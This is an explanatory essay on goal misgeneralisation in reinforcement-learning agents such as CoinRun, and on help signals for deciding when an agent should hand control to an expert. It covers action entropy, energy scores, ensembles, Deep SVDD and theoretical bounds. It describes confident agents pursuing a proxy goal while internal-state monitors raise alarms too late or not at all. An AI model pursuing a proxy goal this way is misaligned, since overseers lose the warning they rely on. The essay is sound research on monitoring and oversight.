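# Can a Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Internal State Tell It When to Ask for Help?

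## Misgeneralised goals and agents that can ask for help

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Engineers use it to train programs that play games and control robots. If its surroundings change slightly after training, an agent can continue to act skilfully but head for the wrong place, and this failure is easy to miss. One proposed safeguard is to let the agent hand control to a person, or to a better-informed program, whenever its situation is unfamiliar. This requires a signal that identifies unfamiliar situations, and the obvious place to look for one is the agent's own neural network. It is unclear whether such a signal arrives before the mistake or only after it, and much of the direct evidence comes from a simple video game, CoinRun.

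### The parts of a trained agent

At each time step the agent receives an observation and takes an action. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of games for testing agents that includes CoinRun. In these games, the observation is a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and the agent has 15 possible actions.

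The *policy* is the rule that turns an observation into an action. Here it is a neural network that outputs a probability for each action, for instance 0.90 for jumping to the right, 0.06 for walking right and a little for everything else. The agent samples its next action from these probabilities. Below, a "confident" agent is one that puts nearly all the probability on one action.

The *reward* is a number that the designers attach to events they want. Training tries to raise the expected return, the average total of future rewards, in which later rewards count for less:

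G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

CoinRun is usually run with a discount factor γ of 0.999, so a reward of 10 for reaching the coin is discounted to about 9.0 if the agent gets there after 100 steps and about 6.1 after 500. At each step, a *value function* predicts the discounted return from the current observation onwards.

The network's inner layers sit between the image and the action probabilities. Their activations for a given observation form the *latent representation*, a list of numbers that is the final layer's only input. If the earlier layers drop some feature of the image, nothing computed from those numbers can recover it.

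Most of the experiments train agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO runs the current policy for a while, then compares the outcome of each action with what the value function predicted. It makes actions that turned out better than predicted more likely and the others less likely, and a clipping rule discourages large changes in any one round. Researchers call the policy the actor and the value function the critic. In the CoinRun agents, the actor and critic share most of a single network.

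*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets afterwards. A situation unlike those in training is out of distribution (OOD).

### The coin and the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents play levels they did not train on. A character starts at the far left of each level and must get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the character dies, when it touches the coin or after 1,000 time steps. An optimal player finishes in 50 to 500 steps. A program generates the levels from random seeds, so an agent that trains on enough of them cannot rely on memorised routes.

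In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained PPO agents on varied levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to a random reachable spot. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Getting the coin had always meant moving right during training, and the agents had learned to move right.

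In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define a goal by the agent's behaviour, so the network need not contain any representation of it. They also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new situation, which excludes failures caused by incompetence.

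Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm and then made the coin invisible. The scores hardly changed, which suggests that the agent collected coins only by running into them while moving right. The agents trained by Langosco and colleagues may have responded to the coin slightly, since they missed it somewhat less often than a policy blind to it would have. The difference is small, but it matters for help requests because an alarm that reads the network's internal state cannot respond to a coin that doesn't affect that state.

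*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal explanation of why a correct reward failed to prevent this. "Move right" is a proxy goal. In some levels, playing perfectly for the proxy is also playing perfectly for the true goal, while in others the two goals require different play. Suppose that a share *p* of training levels are of the second kind, and that training finds a policy whose average return, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within ε of the best possible. If *p* is no larger than ε, a policy that follows the proxy everywhere can meet this standard, because the levels on which it fails are too rare to lower its average by more than ε. In CoinRun *p* was zero. The theorem shows only that such a policy is possible, and experiments are needed to learn whether training produces one. Langosco and colleagues found that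 placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, but designers can use that remedy only if they already suspect that the coin's position is a problem.

A maze game gave the same result. During training the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and the agent still went there after the researchers moved the cheese. In another version, the researchers trained the agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested it in a maze with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time. Training had not established whether colour or shape mattered, so choosing the gem was a mistake only relative to what the designers intended.

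### Losing the skill and losing the goal

An agent can also do badly in a new situation because its skills no longer work there, which is called capability failure. In slides on the same work, Langosco and colleagues illustrate this in CoinRun by changing the contrast of the images the agent receives.

Shah and colleagues produced both failures in one agent. It moved through a 3D world and earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which it had learned to do by following a partner that visited them correctly. When the researchers flipped its view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner efficiently and accumulated penalties. It scored much lower than an agent that does nothing or moves at random, which would usually score 0 or 1.

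Langosco and colleagues also tested whether goal misgeneralisation can be distinguished mathematically from capability failure. For each of several paths through a small gridworld, they compared the explanation that the agent was heading for one of the possible goals with the explanation that it was following a fixed table of reactions. The goal-seeking explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for a path with a misgeneralised goal and about 0.07 for a path that imitated capability failure. But it also had a probability of 0.9999 for a path that reached the intended goal. The calculation can therefore be used to detect purposeful behaviour, but not to determine whether the agent is pursuing the right goal.

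It follows that a help signal with a good record on capability failures may be of no use against misgeneralised goals.

### The request protocol

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a training method that seeks out levels on which the agent falls short. The method needs levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the true goal. They concede that other approaches may be necessary if no such level is available before deployment. One such approach is to let the agent ask for help.

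The protocol involves a novice, the trained agent that may need help, and an expert, the person or policy that supplies actions when the novice asks. At each time step one of the two controls the character. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, write the rule for choosing between them as a coordination policy μ:

xₜ ~ μ(sₜ, φ(πₙ, sₜ)), then aₜ ~ π(sₜ) of whichever xₜ names

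Here sₜ is the current state, πₙ is the novice's policy and φ is an internal representation taken from the novice's network while it computes its action. The output xₜ is either "novice" or "expert", and the character carries out that party's action aₜ. μ uses no information about the expert's inner workings. It chooses again at every step, so control can return to the novice at the next step. In the simplest form of μ, the system computes a number called the help signal at each step and requests help when that number crosses a fixed threshold.

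The problem is hard because the designers have access to the novice and the training levels while building μ, but not to the expert or the new environment. Danesh and colleagues also train an oracle coordination policy with access to the expert and the new environment. The oracle shows how much a good request rule could help, but it does not solve the problem.

Researchers also have to account for how often the agent asks, since otherwise the best plan would be to ask at every step. Danesh and colleagues subtract α·R̄ from the reward on each step that the expert takes, where R̄ is roughly what the expert earns per step and the user sets α between 0 and 1. If an expert earns 10 points in 100 steps, R̄ is 0.1. With α at 0.5, twenty requests lower the score by one point. With α at 1, handing over the whole task earns about nothing. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a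 Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tests help requests in CoinRun itself. It leaves the reward unchanged and reports performance at each request rate, the share of time steps on which the novice asks. Under either scheme, a method has to beat a random baseline that asks with a fixed probability at every step, because a competent expert who takes over often enough will raise the score whatever prompted the requests.

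### Early and late alarms

A request for help is useful if it comes before the mistaken action (an early alarm) rather than only after the mistake or its consequences (a late alarm). In a CoinRun level where the coin lies partway along, the mistake is jumping over the coin.

| Moment | A request at this moment |
|---|---|
| The coin comes into view | Early alarm: the expert has time to steer towards the coin |
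| The agent is about to jump | Early alarm, and the last moment at which a single expert action would suffice |
| The agent lands beyond the coin | Late alarm: the expert has to turn round and go back |
| The agent reaches the right wall and the level does not end | Late alarm: the way back is now as long as it can be |
| Time runs out | Too late for any request; the reward is 0 |

A single action is enough only in the best case. The novice regains control on the next step and may jump, so the signal often has to stay above its threshold until the character touches the coin.

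A late alarm in CoinRun can still be useful. An agent that reaches the wall at step 200 has 800 steps left, so an expert who keeps control may have time to walk it back if the terrain allows. By contrast, an alarm raised after a robot has dropped a glass comes too late to prevent the damage.

### Why competence hides the mistake

A signal computed from the novice's network can react only to something that changes in that network. When the novice's skills break down, there is some reason to expect such a change, because no action looks clearly right and the action probabilities may spread out. But an agent that runs past a coin is doing what it practised for 200 million time steps, on familiar terrain. Its action probabilities reflect which move will carry it safely to the right, not whether it should be going right, so the probability of its preferred move can stay high all the way to the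 wall.

Recent work supports the premise that agents stay coherent in unfamiliar settings. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used PPO to train 108 agents to reach particular coloured shapes in mazes, then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairings. Nothing in training dictated which of the two to choose. Yet by giving each object a single score for each agent, the researchers could predict which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of unseen pairs, compared with 50% by guessing. The mazes were small, and consistent choices between objects don't measure an agent's confidence at each step. Still, the result is evidence against expecting an agent that may have learned the wrong goal to show it by hesitating.

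An alarm that waited for a drop in the value function's reward forecast would probably not go off as the agent passed the coin. Langosco and colleagues examined the forecasts of the critic, which learns the value function, on 950 CoinRun images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The forecast was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The actor and the critic also relied on different proxies. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases, although the critic's forecast peaked just before the wall.

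An agent may not change its behaviour even when it directly observes evidence that it is failing. Shah and colleagues' 3D agent could observe its past rewards, but it kept following the bad partner as the penalties accumulated.

In CoinRun, the clearest difference from training appears at the right wall. During training, a character at the wall was beside the coin and the level was about to end. When the coin is in the middle of the level instead, the character stands at the wall and nothing happens. A request for help there is easy to explain but too late, and Trinh and colleagues found that requests based on action probabilities came mostly there. The image of a coin in the middle of a level is also new, so if the latent representation keeps a trace of that coin, a detector fitted to ordinary levels could react before the character jumps.

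### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Mathematical guarantees can establish what an agent would have to know, and how often it would have to ask for help, to keep its mistakes within a bound, but they cannot show that a trained network meets those conditions. The CoinRun test combines a misgeneralised goal with real requests, so it can show when the agent asks for help, though only for one game and one training algorithm. Comparisons across many environments can show whether a signal generally beats asking at random. However, the novices in those comparisons may fail because they lack skill, and a signal that works for them would not necessarily work for an agent with the wrong goal. Studies of what the networks represent address the missing trace of the coin most directly. If the latent representation contains no trace of the coin, no signal built on it could give an early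 warning for the right reason. Experiments with robots and language-model agents can show how early a warning arrives in more realistic tasks, but unless the agent was competently pursuing the wrong goal, applying the result to goal misgeneralisation remains an inference.

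## How a help signal is computed from an agent's network

While a novice chooses an action, its network already computes most of what a help signal needs. The final layer turns the latent representation into one number per action, the *logit*, and the softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The simplest help signals condense these numbers into one. For example, an agent with three possible actions might have logits of 2 for jumping, 1 for walking and 0 for standing still. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The table gives seven signals for this agent and for a second agent whose logits are each 3 higher.

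| Signal | Formula | Logits (2, 1, 0) | Logits (5, 4, 3) | Ask when the signal is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | max pᵢ | 0.67 | 0.67 | low |
| Probability of the sampled action | pₖ, where k is the action drawn | 0.67, 0.24 or 0.09 | 0.67, 0.24 or 0.09 | low |
| Margin | largest pᵢ minus second largest | 0.42 | 0.42 | low |
| Entropy | −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ | 0.83 | 0.83 | high |
| Largest logit | max zᵢ | 2 | 5 | low |
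| Logit of the sampled action | zₖ | 2, 1 or 0 | 5, 4 or 3 | low |
| Log-sum-exp | ln Σ exp(zᵢ) | 2.41 | 5.41 | low |

Trinh and colleagues tested all of these signals in CoinRun except the margin and the log-sum-exp. Danesh and colleagues included those two in their benchmark but left out the two signals that depend on the sampled action.

Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability across actions. It is 0 when one action has all the probability and highest when all actions are equally likely. In nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), the maximum is 1.10 for three actions and 2.71 for the 15 actions in CoinRun.

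The signals can rank the same two situations differently. Suppose the probabilities are (0.5, 0.5, 0) in the first situation and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) in the second, so the largest is 0.5 in both. The first has the smaller margin (0 versus 0.25), so it is more doubtful under a margin rule. The second has the higher entropy (1.04 versus 0.69), so it is more doubtful under an entropy rule.

Signals based on the sampled action also depend on chance. With a threshold of 0.3, the agent in the example never asks under the largest-probability rule, but under the sampled-probability rule it asks about a third of the time, whenever it draws walking or standing still. The sampled-probability rule makes the agent ask just before it does something it rarely does, but it also makes a fairly confident agent ask now and then only because it drew an unlikely action. The average of −ln pₖ over many draws is the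 entropy, so a single draw gives a noisy estimate of it.

### What the level of the logits adds

The two agents in the table behave identically, because the softmax function cancels any amount added to every logit. Only the signals that use the logits directly differ between them. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, argue that this level is worth keeping. They worked with image classifiers, which assign pictures to categories through the same softmax function. Their *energy* is the negative of the log-sum-exp, and an unfamiliar image should have a high energy. The relation to the largest probability is exact:

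ln(max pᵢ) = max zᵢ − ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

In the example, 2 − 2.41 = −0.41, which is the logarithm of 0.67. If an unfamiliar image lowers both terms on the right by the same amount, the largest probability does not change. Liu and colleagues show something close to this with a classifier trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The largest probability was 1.0 for one of those photographs and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, but the log-sum-exp was 11.19 for the photograph and 7.11 for the house number.

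They then tested both scores on six collections of unfamiliar images, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones. On average, 51% of the unfamiliar images wrongly passed with the largest probability, and 33% with the log-sum-exp. But on another measure, the chance that a familiar image scores higher than an unfamiliar one, the largest probability did better on two of the six collections.

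It is less clear that the result should carry over to a policy. Liu and colleagues reason that training a classifier on correct labels lowers the energy of familiar images. But the classifier's training loss and PPO's policy update both depend on the logits only through the probabilities, so adding a constant to every logit changes neither. Training therefore does not directly fix the level of the logits, and only experiments can show whether that level drops when an agent meets something new.

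Danesh and colleagues define the energy-based score as the log-sum-exp of the logits in one passage and as the negative of that in another. Their novice asks for help when its confidence score is low. Only the first definition fits this rule, because the second would make the novice ask when its logits were high.

### Uncertainty from chance and uncertainty from ignorance

Researchers distinguish *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. *Bayesian Topological Convolutional Neural Nets* (2025) explains that more data reduces only epistemic uncertainty. Practice can't teach an agent which way a randomly moving obstacle will go next, but training on more varied levels can teach it that a coin may appear halfway along a level. Misgeneralised goals also come from a lack of knowledge, which is why a few training levels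 with a displaced coin did so much to correct the CoinRun agents.

A help signal should respond to the agent's ignorance, and the output of a single network is a poor measure of it. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) shows this formally. If a learner treats a single predicted distribution as exactly right, its epistemic uncertainty is zero however spread out the distribution is, and all the entropy is attributed to chance.

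*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) illustrates the problem with five networks trained on points along a line. Each point was labelled 0 or 1, and there were no training points between −2 and 2. Where the two labels overlapped in the data, the networks' entropy was high, as it should be. In the gap, an individual network's entropy could be high, low or anything in between.

A classifier's probabilities are supposed to match how often each label occurs, but a policy's are supposed to earn reward, so they can be a misleading measure of uncertainty. If going over an obstacle is as good as going under it, a policy can split its probability evenly between the two without losing reward. Its entropy is then high, and a rule based on action probabilities would trigger a request for help that the agent doesn't need. The same rule would trigger no request when an agent runs confidently past a coin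 that has been moved, even though the agent does need help there.

### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

One way to look for ignorance is to train several networks on the same task and compare their answers. Where the training data settled the matter, the members of such an *ensemble* should agree, and elsewhere they may not. The usual measure, which *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) traces to Houlsby and colleagues, subtracts the average entropy of the members from the entropy of their averaged prediction. With M members, and H for entropy:

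ignorance = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ), where p̄ = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ

The first term is the total uncertainty and the second is the part due to chance. The difference is the *mutual information* between the prediction and the choice of network, which is how much one would learn about the prediction from knowing which network made it. An example with two networks choosing between jumping and walking shows how this works.

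| Probability of jumping, member 1 and member 2 | Total entropy | Average entropy of the members | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

In the first row, both members are indifferent, and the measure is zero, as it should be. In the second, they are confident but contradict each other, which is the pattern an ensemble is meant to detect. The third row shows what to expect if both members have learned to run right and are about to jump over the coin. The ensemble's signal is zero there, and any measure of disagreement would have the same problem. The difference can never exceed the total entropy, which is low when the members confidently agree.

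*Monte Carlo dropout* approximates an ensemble but needs only one training run, rather than one for each member. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units on each pass during training, so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. The Monte Carlo version keeps doing this after training and runs the same observation through the network many times. Each pass counts as one ensemble member, and *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) applies the same formula to both methods. However, all the passes share one set of learned weights. If those weights encode "move right", there is little reason to expect that switching off random units would make the agent seek coins.

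Policies can also disagree when nothing is wrong. If two routes to the coin are equally short, one member may have learned the upper route and another the lower. Both are right, but the measure indicates ignorance at the fork. Conversely, two members with different goals recommend the same moves until their routes diverge, so their disagreement appears just in time for the agent to ask for help. *Looking at the posterior* (2022), which uses these entropy measures on neural networks, calls them flawed but useful in practice.

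### How much agents trained alike differ

An ensemble can reveal a misgeneralised goal only if its members have generalised differently. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, provide the best evidence on how often that happens. They reused the maze in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. They first found that shrinking the picture to the 64 by 64 pixels the agent receives erased line-shaped objects about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time, so in the original test the agent often could not have chosen the red line.

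Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze in which both objects stayed visible. A training run took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, and they trained over 1,000 agents. Within each experiment they changed only the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the training levels. They tested each agent on 1,000 new levels and measured skill by the number of steps it took to reach an object. A trained agent usually needed about 4 steps and a random one 96.

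Of the first 100 agents, most strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference and were just as skilful. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents went for the green line, while others still went for the gem. This seems to be because a yellow pixel is bright in both the red and green channels of an image, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel, and nothing in training favours one over the other. The researchers checked this in mazes with black backgrounds, where an agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line. They had expected a stronger relationship, and some agents seem to have learned something about shape too.

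An ensemble is likely to capture the split over the green line. If half of all possible agents prefer each object, an ensemble of five will contain both kinds 94% of the time. The red line is harder. If only 5% of agents depart from the majority, an ensemble of five will include one of them just 23% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one stayed skilful while strongly preferring a white gem to a yellow line. An ensemble of five would have about a 1% chance of including an agent that rare.

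These figures are only indicative, because the study recorded where the agents went but did not combine them into an ensemble or measure their disagreement at each step. They suggest that the method might work where training did not clearly favour either of two options, since the agents are then likely to disagree. Disagreement is unlikely where some feature of the images or the network leads nearly every agent to the same proxy. CoinRun looks like the second case, because running right earned full reward on every training level.

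### Deep SVDD and the distance from familiar observations

Another approach ignores the agent's confidence and measures how unusual its observation is. Trinh and colleagues used Deep Support Vector Data Description (Deep SVDD), a method that Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, developed for finding anomalies without examples of them. It trains a separate network g, with weights W, to map every familiar observation x close to a fixed point c:

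minimise over W: (1/n) Σᵢ ‖g(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖²

The first term is the average squared distance from c over n training observations, and the second discourages large weights. After training, the anomaly score of a new observation is its squared distance from c, ‖g(x; W) − c‖². If c is (1, 1), an observation mapped to (1.1, 0.9) scores 0.02 and one mapped to (2, 3) scores 5. To map all the training data near one point, the network has to learn features the data share, and an observation without those features should land further away.

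A network can minimise this objective by outputting c for every input, but it then gives every anomaly a score of zero. Ruff and colleagues call this *hypersphere collapse*. They prevent it by fixing c before training, usually at the average output of the untrained network, and by removing the constant "bias" terms that would let the network output c regardless of its input. A second version also learns a radius R and penalises only the observations outside it. Its parameter ν caps the share of training observations that may fall outside the radius, so this version suits data that already contain some anomalies.

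Deep SVDD worked well on simple images but much less well on complicated ones. Ruff and colleagues trained it on one category at a time and measured the chance that it ranked an image from another category as more anomalous than one from the training category. This ranged from 88% to nearly 100% for handwritten digits, and from 51%, hardly better than guessing, to 76% for small colour photographs. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) gives one possible reason. The method pulls the training data towards the centre but does not make it fill the sphere around it, so an unfamiliar observation can land in the empty space and look normal.

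The choice of input matters a lot when building a detector for an agent. Trinh and colleagues collected observations while the novice played ordinary training levels. They used these to build two detectors, one that takes the raw images and one that takes the novice's latent representation of each image.

The coin covers very few of the raw image's 4,096 pixels, while backgrounds, ground colours and monsters take up far more space and vary from level to level. The detector has to pick up the combination of a coin and more level beyond it, which is new to the novice. A visible coin alone is not new, because the novice saw one at the end of every training level it completed.

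The latent representation is much more compact, and training has filtered out a lot of the scenery. Training may also have filtered out information about the coin, and if so, no adjustment to Deep SVDD could recover it.

Danesh and colleagues also tried the novice's action probabilities as input, and every combination of the three inputs. They ran Deep SVDD from a standard software package with its default settings, so it was not tuned to the task. In both studies, the detector scores each observation on its own, unlike detectors that learn how the environment normally changes from one step to the next.

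### Setting the threshold

Each of these signals needs a threshold, which the designers have to choose without seeing the new environment. Trinh and colleagues ran the novice on ordinary training levels, recorded the signal at every step and used percentiles of the recorded values as thresholds. Suppose ten recorded values of the largest probability are 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.62 and 0.55. With a threshold of 0.70, the novice asks for help on the two steps with lower values, which is 20% of these steps. For signals that rise with uncertainty, such as entropy or the Deep SVDD score, a threshold at the 80th percentile gives the same request rate.

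Setting the threshold at a percentile fixes how often the agent asks for help on the training levels, including when it doesn't need help. With a threshold at the 5th percentile, the agent makes ten requests on average in a familiar level of 200 steps. An error rate that is acceptable for classifying single images can therefore be a nuisance when an agent makes a decision at every step.

In a new environment, the request rate is the share of new values that fall below the old threshold. The novice will ask at every step if its skills break down and its largest probability hovers around 0.4, but it will never ask if it confidently pursues the wrong goal and that probability stays at 0.95. A signal based on logits can also change for reasons unrelated to the agent's behaviour. If the new environment raised every logit by 3, as in the opening example, the largest logit might exceed its threshold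 at every step even though the action probabilities had not changed.

In CoinRun with the coin moved, Trinh and colleagues found that setting the threshold for the action-based signals at the *p*th percentile led to requests on very nearly *p*% of steps, which the percentile method did not guarantee. This makes the expert's time easier to plan, but it is discouraging evidence about the signals, because the request rate should have risen well above *p*% if moving the coin had made the novice much less confident overall. However, the overall rate does not show when the requests came, and the expert's interventions also affected which situations the novice encountered.

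For the signals computed from logits, Danesh and colleagues instead treated every tenth percentile as a candidate threshold and chose the one that scored best in a rehearsal on the training levels. They computed the percentiles from the signal's values over 64 runs of a deliberately undertrained copy of the novice. A threshold at the 20th percentile of the copy's values therefore won't necessarily make the real novice ask for help 20% of the time, even on levels it knows. If the real novice is more confident than the copy, it will ask less often.

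## What theory guarantees about asking for help

A threshold chosen on the training levels does not guarantee how many mistakes an agent will make elsewhere. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives conditions under which an agent that asks for help has such a guarantee. The results apply whether a mistake comes from a wrong goal or a missing skill, but they concern an idealised agent that learns only from an expert's answers, not a network trained on reward.

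### Multiplying the chances

Most learning theory judges an agent by its average performance. A typical guarantee is that the average loss per step approaches zero, which still permits 1,000 mistakes in a million steps. That is little comfort if a single mistake can wreck a robot. Plaut and colleagues therefore define the payoff at each step as the probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, given that none has happened so far. Over T steps, the agent's overall chance is the product of its payoffs:

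μ₁(x₁, y₁) × μ₂(x₂, y₂) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T)

Here xₜ is the input at step t and yₜ is the action. Because the payoffs are multiplied across steps, small risks compound quickly. A payoff of 0.999 at every step gives a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely, and a payoff of 0.9999 gives 90%.

At each step the agent either acts alone or asks the expert (the "mentor" in the paper), who shows what they would do. The agent starts with no knowledge and never observes a payoff, because in reality people find out whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. Since the expert may be imperfect, the agent's *regret* is the logarithm of the expert's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the logarithm of its own. If those chances are 0.99 and 0.90, the regret is about 0.095. The aim is for both the total regret and the request rate to approach zero as T grows.

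An agent rarely sees exactly the same input twice, so the expert's answers are useful only if they carry over to similar inputs. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption *local generalisation*:

|μₜ(x, expert's action at x) − μₜ(x, expert's action at x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

The right-hand side is the distance between the two inputs multiplied by a constant L. If L is 2 and the inputs are 0.01 apart, using one input's answer for the other lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.02. Plaut and colleagues give the example of an X-ray, where if a 3 mm spot is harmless, an otherwise similar 3.1 mm spot probably is too.

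### Why asking rarely can fail

Plaut and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions alone, any algorithm whose request rate falls to zero has a worst-case probability of causing catastrophe that approaches 1 as T grows. This is true even if the expert never causes a catastrophe.

The proof constructs an environment from many small, unrelated problems. Each input is a random point on a line from 0 to 1, and the agent has two possible actions. The researchers divide the line into f equal sections and choose separately for each section which action is safe. The safe action always has a payoff of 1. The other action's payoff is 1 at the edges of the section and falls to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle, the steepest drop that local generalisation allows. An answer in one section provides no information about the others, so the agent has to guess in any section where it has never asked for help,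 and about half its guesses are wrong.

Suppose L is 1 and the agent makes 1,000 requests in a million steps. The proof uses about 31,600 sections (the square root of the product of requests and steps), and about 97% of them contain no request. Each wrong guess has an average 8-in-a-million risk of causing catastrophe, but the agent makes nearly half a million wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 2%. With 10,000 requests in 100 million steps, that chance is about 4 in a million.

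This environment is unusually difficult. The proof uses narrower sections for longer runs, so it does not show that there is one fixed environment in which every agent eventually fails. The expert's choices in one section also don't help the agent predict those in the next.

### When a guarantee is possible

The agent's prospects are much better if the expert's policy has a pattern that the agent can learn. Plaut and colleagues assume that the policy belongs to a known class with a finite *VC dimension*. This is the size of the largest set of inputs for which every possible assignment of two actions matches some policy in the class. Rules of the form "jump if the obstacle is closer than some distance" have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them jumps for a distant obstacle but not for a nearer one. In the hostile environment, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows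 without limit.

This version of the guarantee also requires that the inputs not be too concentrated in any small region. A second version allows an adversary to pick every input but requires a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter condition under which a learner that sees every correct answer can keep its mistakes below a fixed number.

The algorithm combines a standard learning method, Hedge, with a test for unfamiliar inputs. Hedge gives each candidate policy a weight and usually picks one at random, with probability proportional to its weight. At randomly chosen steps, the agent asks the expert and lowers the weights of the policies that disagreed. The test then compares the current input with the nearest stored input for which the expert recommended the action the chosen policy proposes. If the distance between them exceeds a threshold, the agent asks for help.

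Hedge limits the number of mistakes. The test limits the risk from each one, since the agent acts alone only if the expert recommended the same action for a nearby input. Multiplying the two limits gives a bound on the total risk. If each input is a single number, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about T^(1/3) mistakes in T steps, each of which adds a risk of about T^(−2/3). In a million steps, this comes to 100 mistakes with a risk of 1 in 10,000 each, or 1% in total. In a billion steps, it comes to 1,000 mistakes with a risk of 1 in a million each, or 0.1% in total. The request rate falls from about 10% to about 3%. A longer run can have a lower total risk because the algorithm sets a stricter distance threshold when T is larger.

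The test considers both the observation and the agent's proposed action, whereas Deep SVDD gives an observation the same score whatever the agent is about to do. For example, the algorithm could treat a ledge with a coin on it as familiar if the agent proposes walking and unfamiliar if it proposes jumping.

### Environments that never reset

An agent can avoid catastrophe and still achieve nothing. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the guarantee to ordinary reward in a Markov decision process, an environment in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Many proofs about such environments assume regular resets, like the start of a new level in CoinRun, or that the agent can always return to where it was. Without an assumption like these, trial and error can fail at the first step. In the paper's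 example, one untried action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which without asking.

Regret now means the expert's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state and follow their own paths. If the expert takes the good branch and the agent takes the bad one, the agent's regret grows at every later step. Some earlier definitions would count this agent as successful because they compare it only with what it could still achieve after its mistake.

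The proof splits regret into the loss from reaching worse states than the expert and the loss from choosing worse actions in those states. An agent that strays from the expert's path loses at most all the remaining reward. If its total risk of straying is at most δ, its regret is at most about δ × (T + 1). Under the first paper's guarantee, δ shrinks as T grows, so the regret per step shrinks too.

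Regret and requests are then both *sublinear* in T, which means that the totals may keep growing, but more slowly than the number of steps. For example, when a single number describes the state, the bound on requests is about 1,000 for a run of 10,000 steps and 31,600 for a run of a million. That is 10% of steps in the shorter run and about 3% in the longer one. When n numbers describe the state, both bounds grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table expresses this as a share of all steps, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

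| Numbers describing the state | T = 10,000 | T = 1 million | T = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| 10 | 66% | 53% | 43% |
| 100 | 96% | 93% | 91% |
| 12,288 (a CoinRun image) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With 100 numbers, T would have to reach 10²⁰² before the bound fell to 10%. For raw CoinRun images (64 by 64 pixels in three colours), the guarantee allows the agent to ask at practically every step. These are upper limits, and an agent could ask much less often in practice. Plaut and colleagues concede that the bounds are only barely sublinear in high dimensions. They suggest giving the agent some data at the start, because otherwise it has to ask for help across the whole space of states. A novice trained in CoinRun has plenty of experience, but none of it shows what to do when the coin is in the middle of a level.

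### What counts as similar

Both guarantees depend on measuring the distance between situations correctly. In the first paper, Plaut and colleagues show that without local generalisation an agent cannot reliably avoid catastrophe, even if the expert's policy has a finite VC dimension. Their algorithm needs the exact distance to the nearest relevant answer, but not the value of L or a way to encode situations as numbers.

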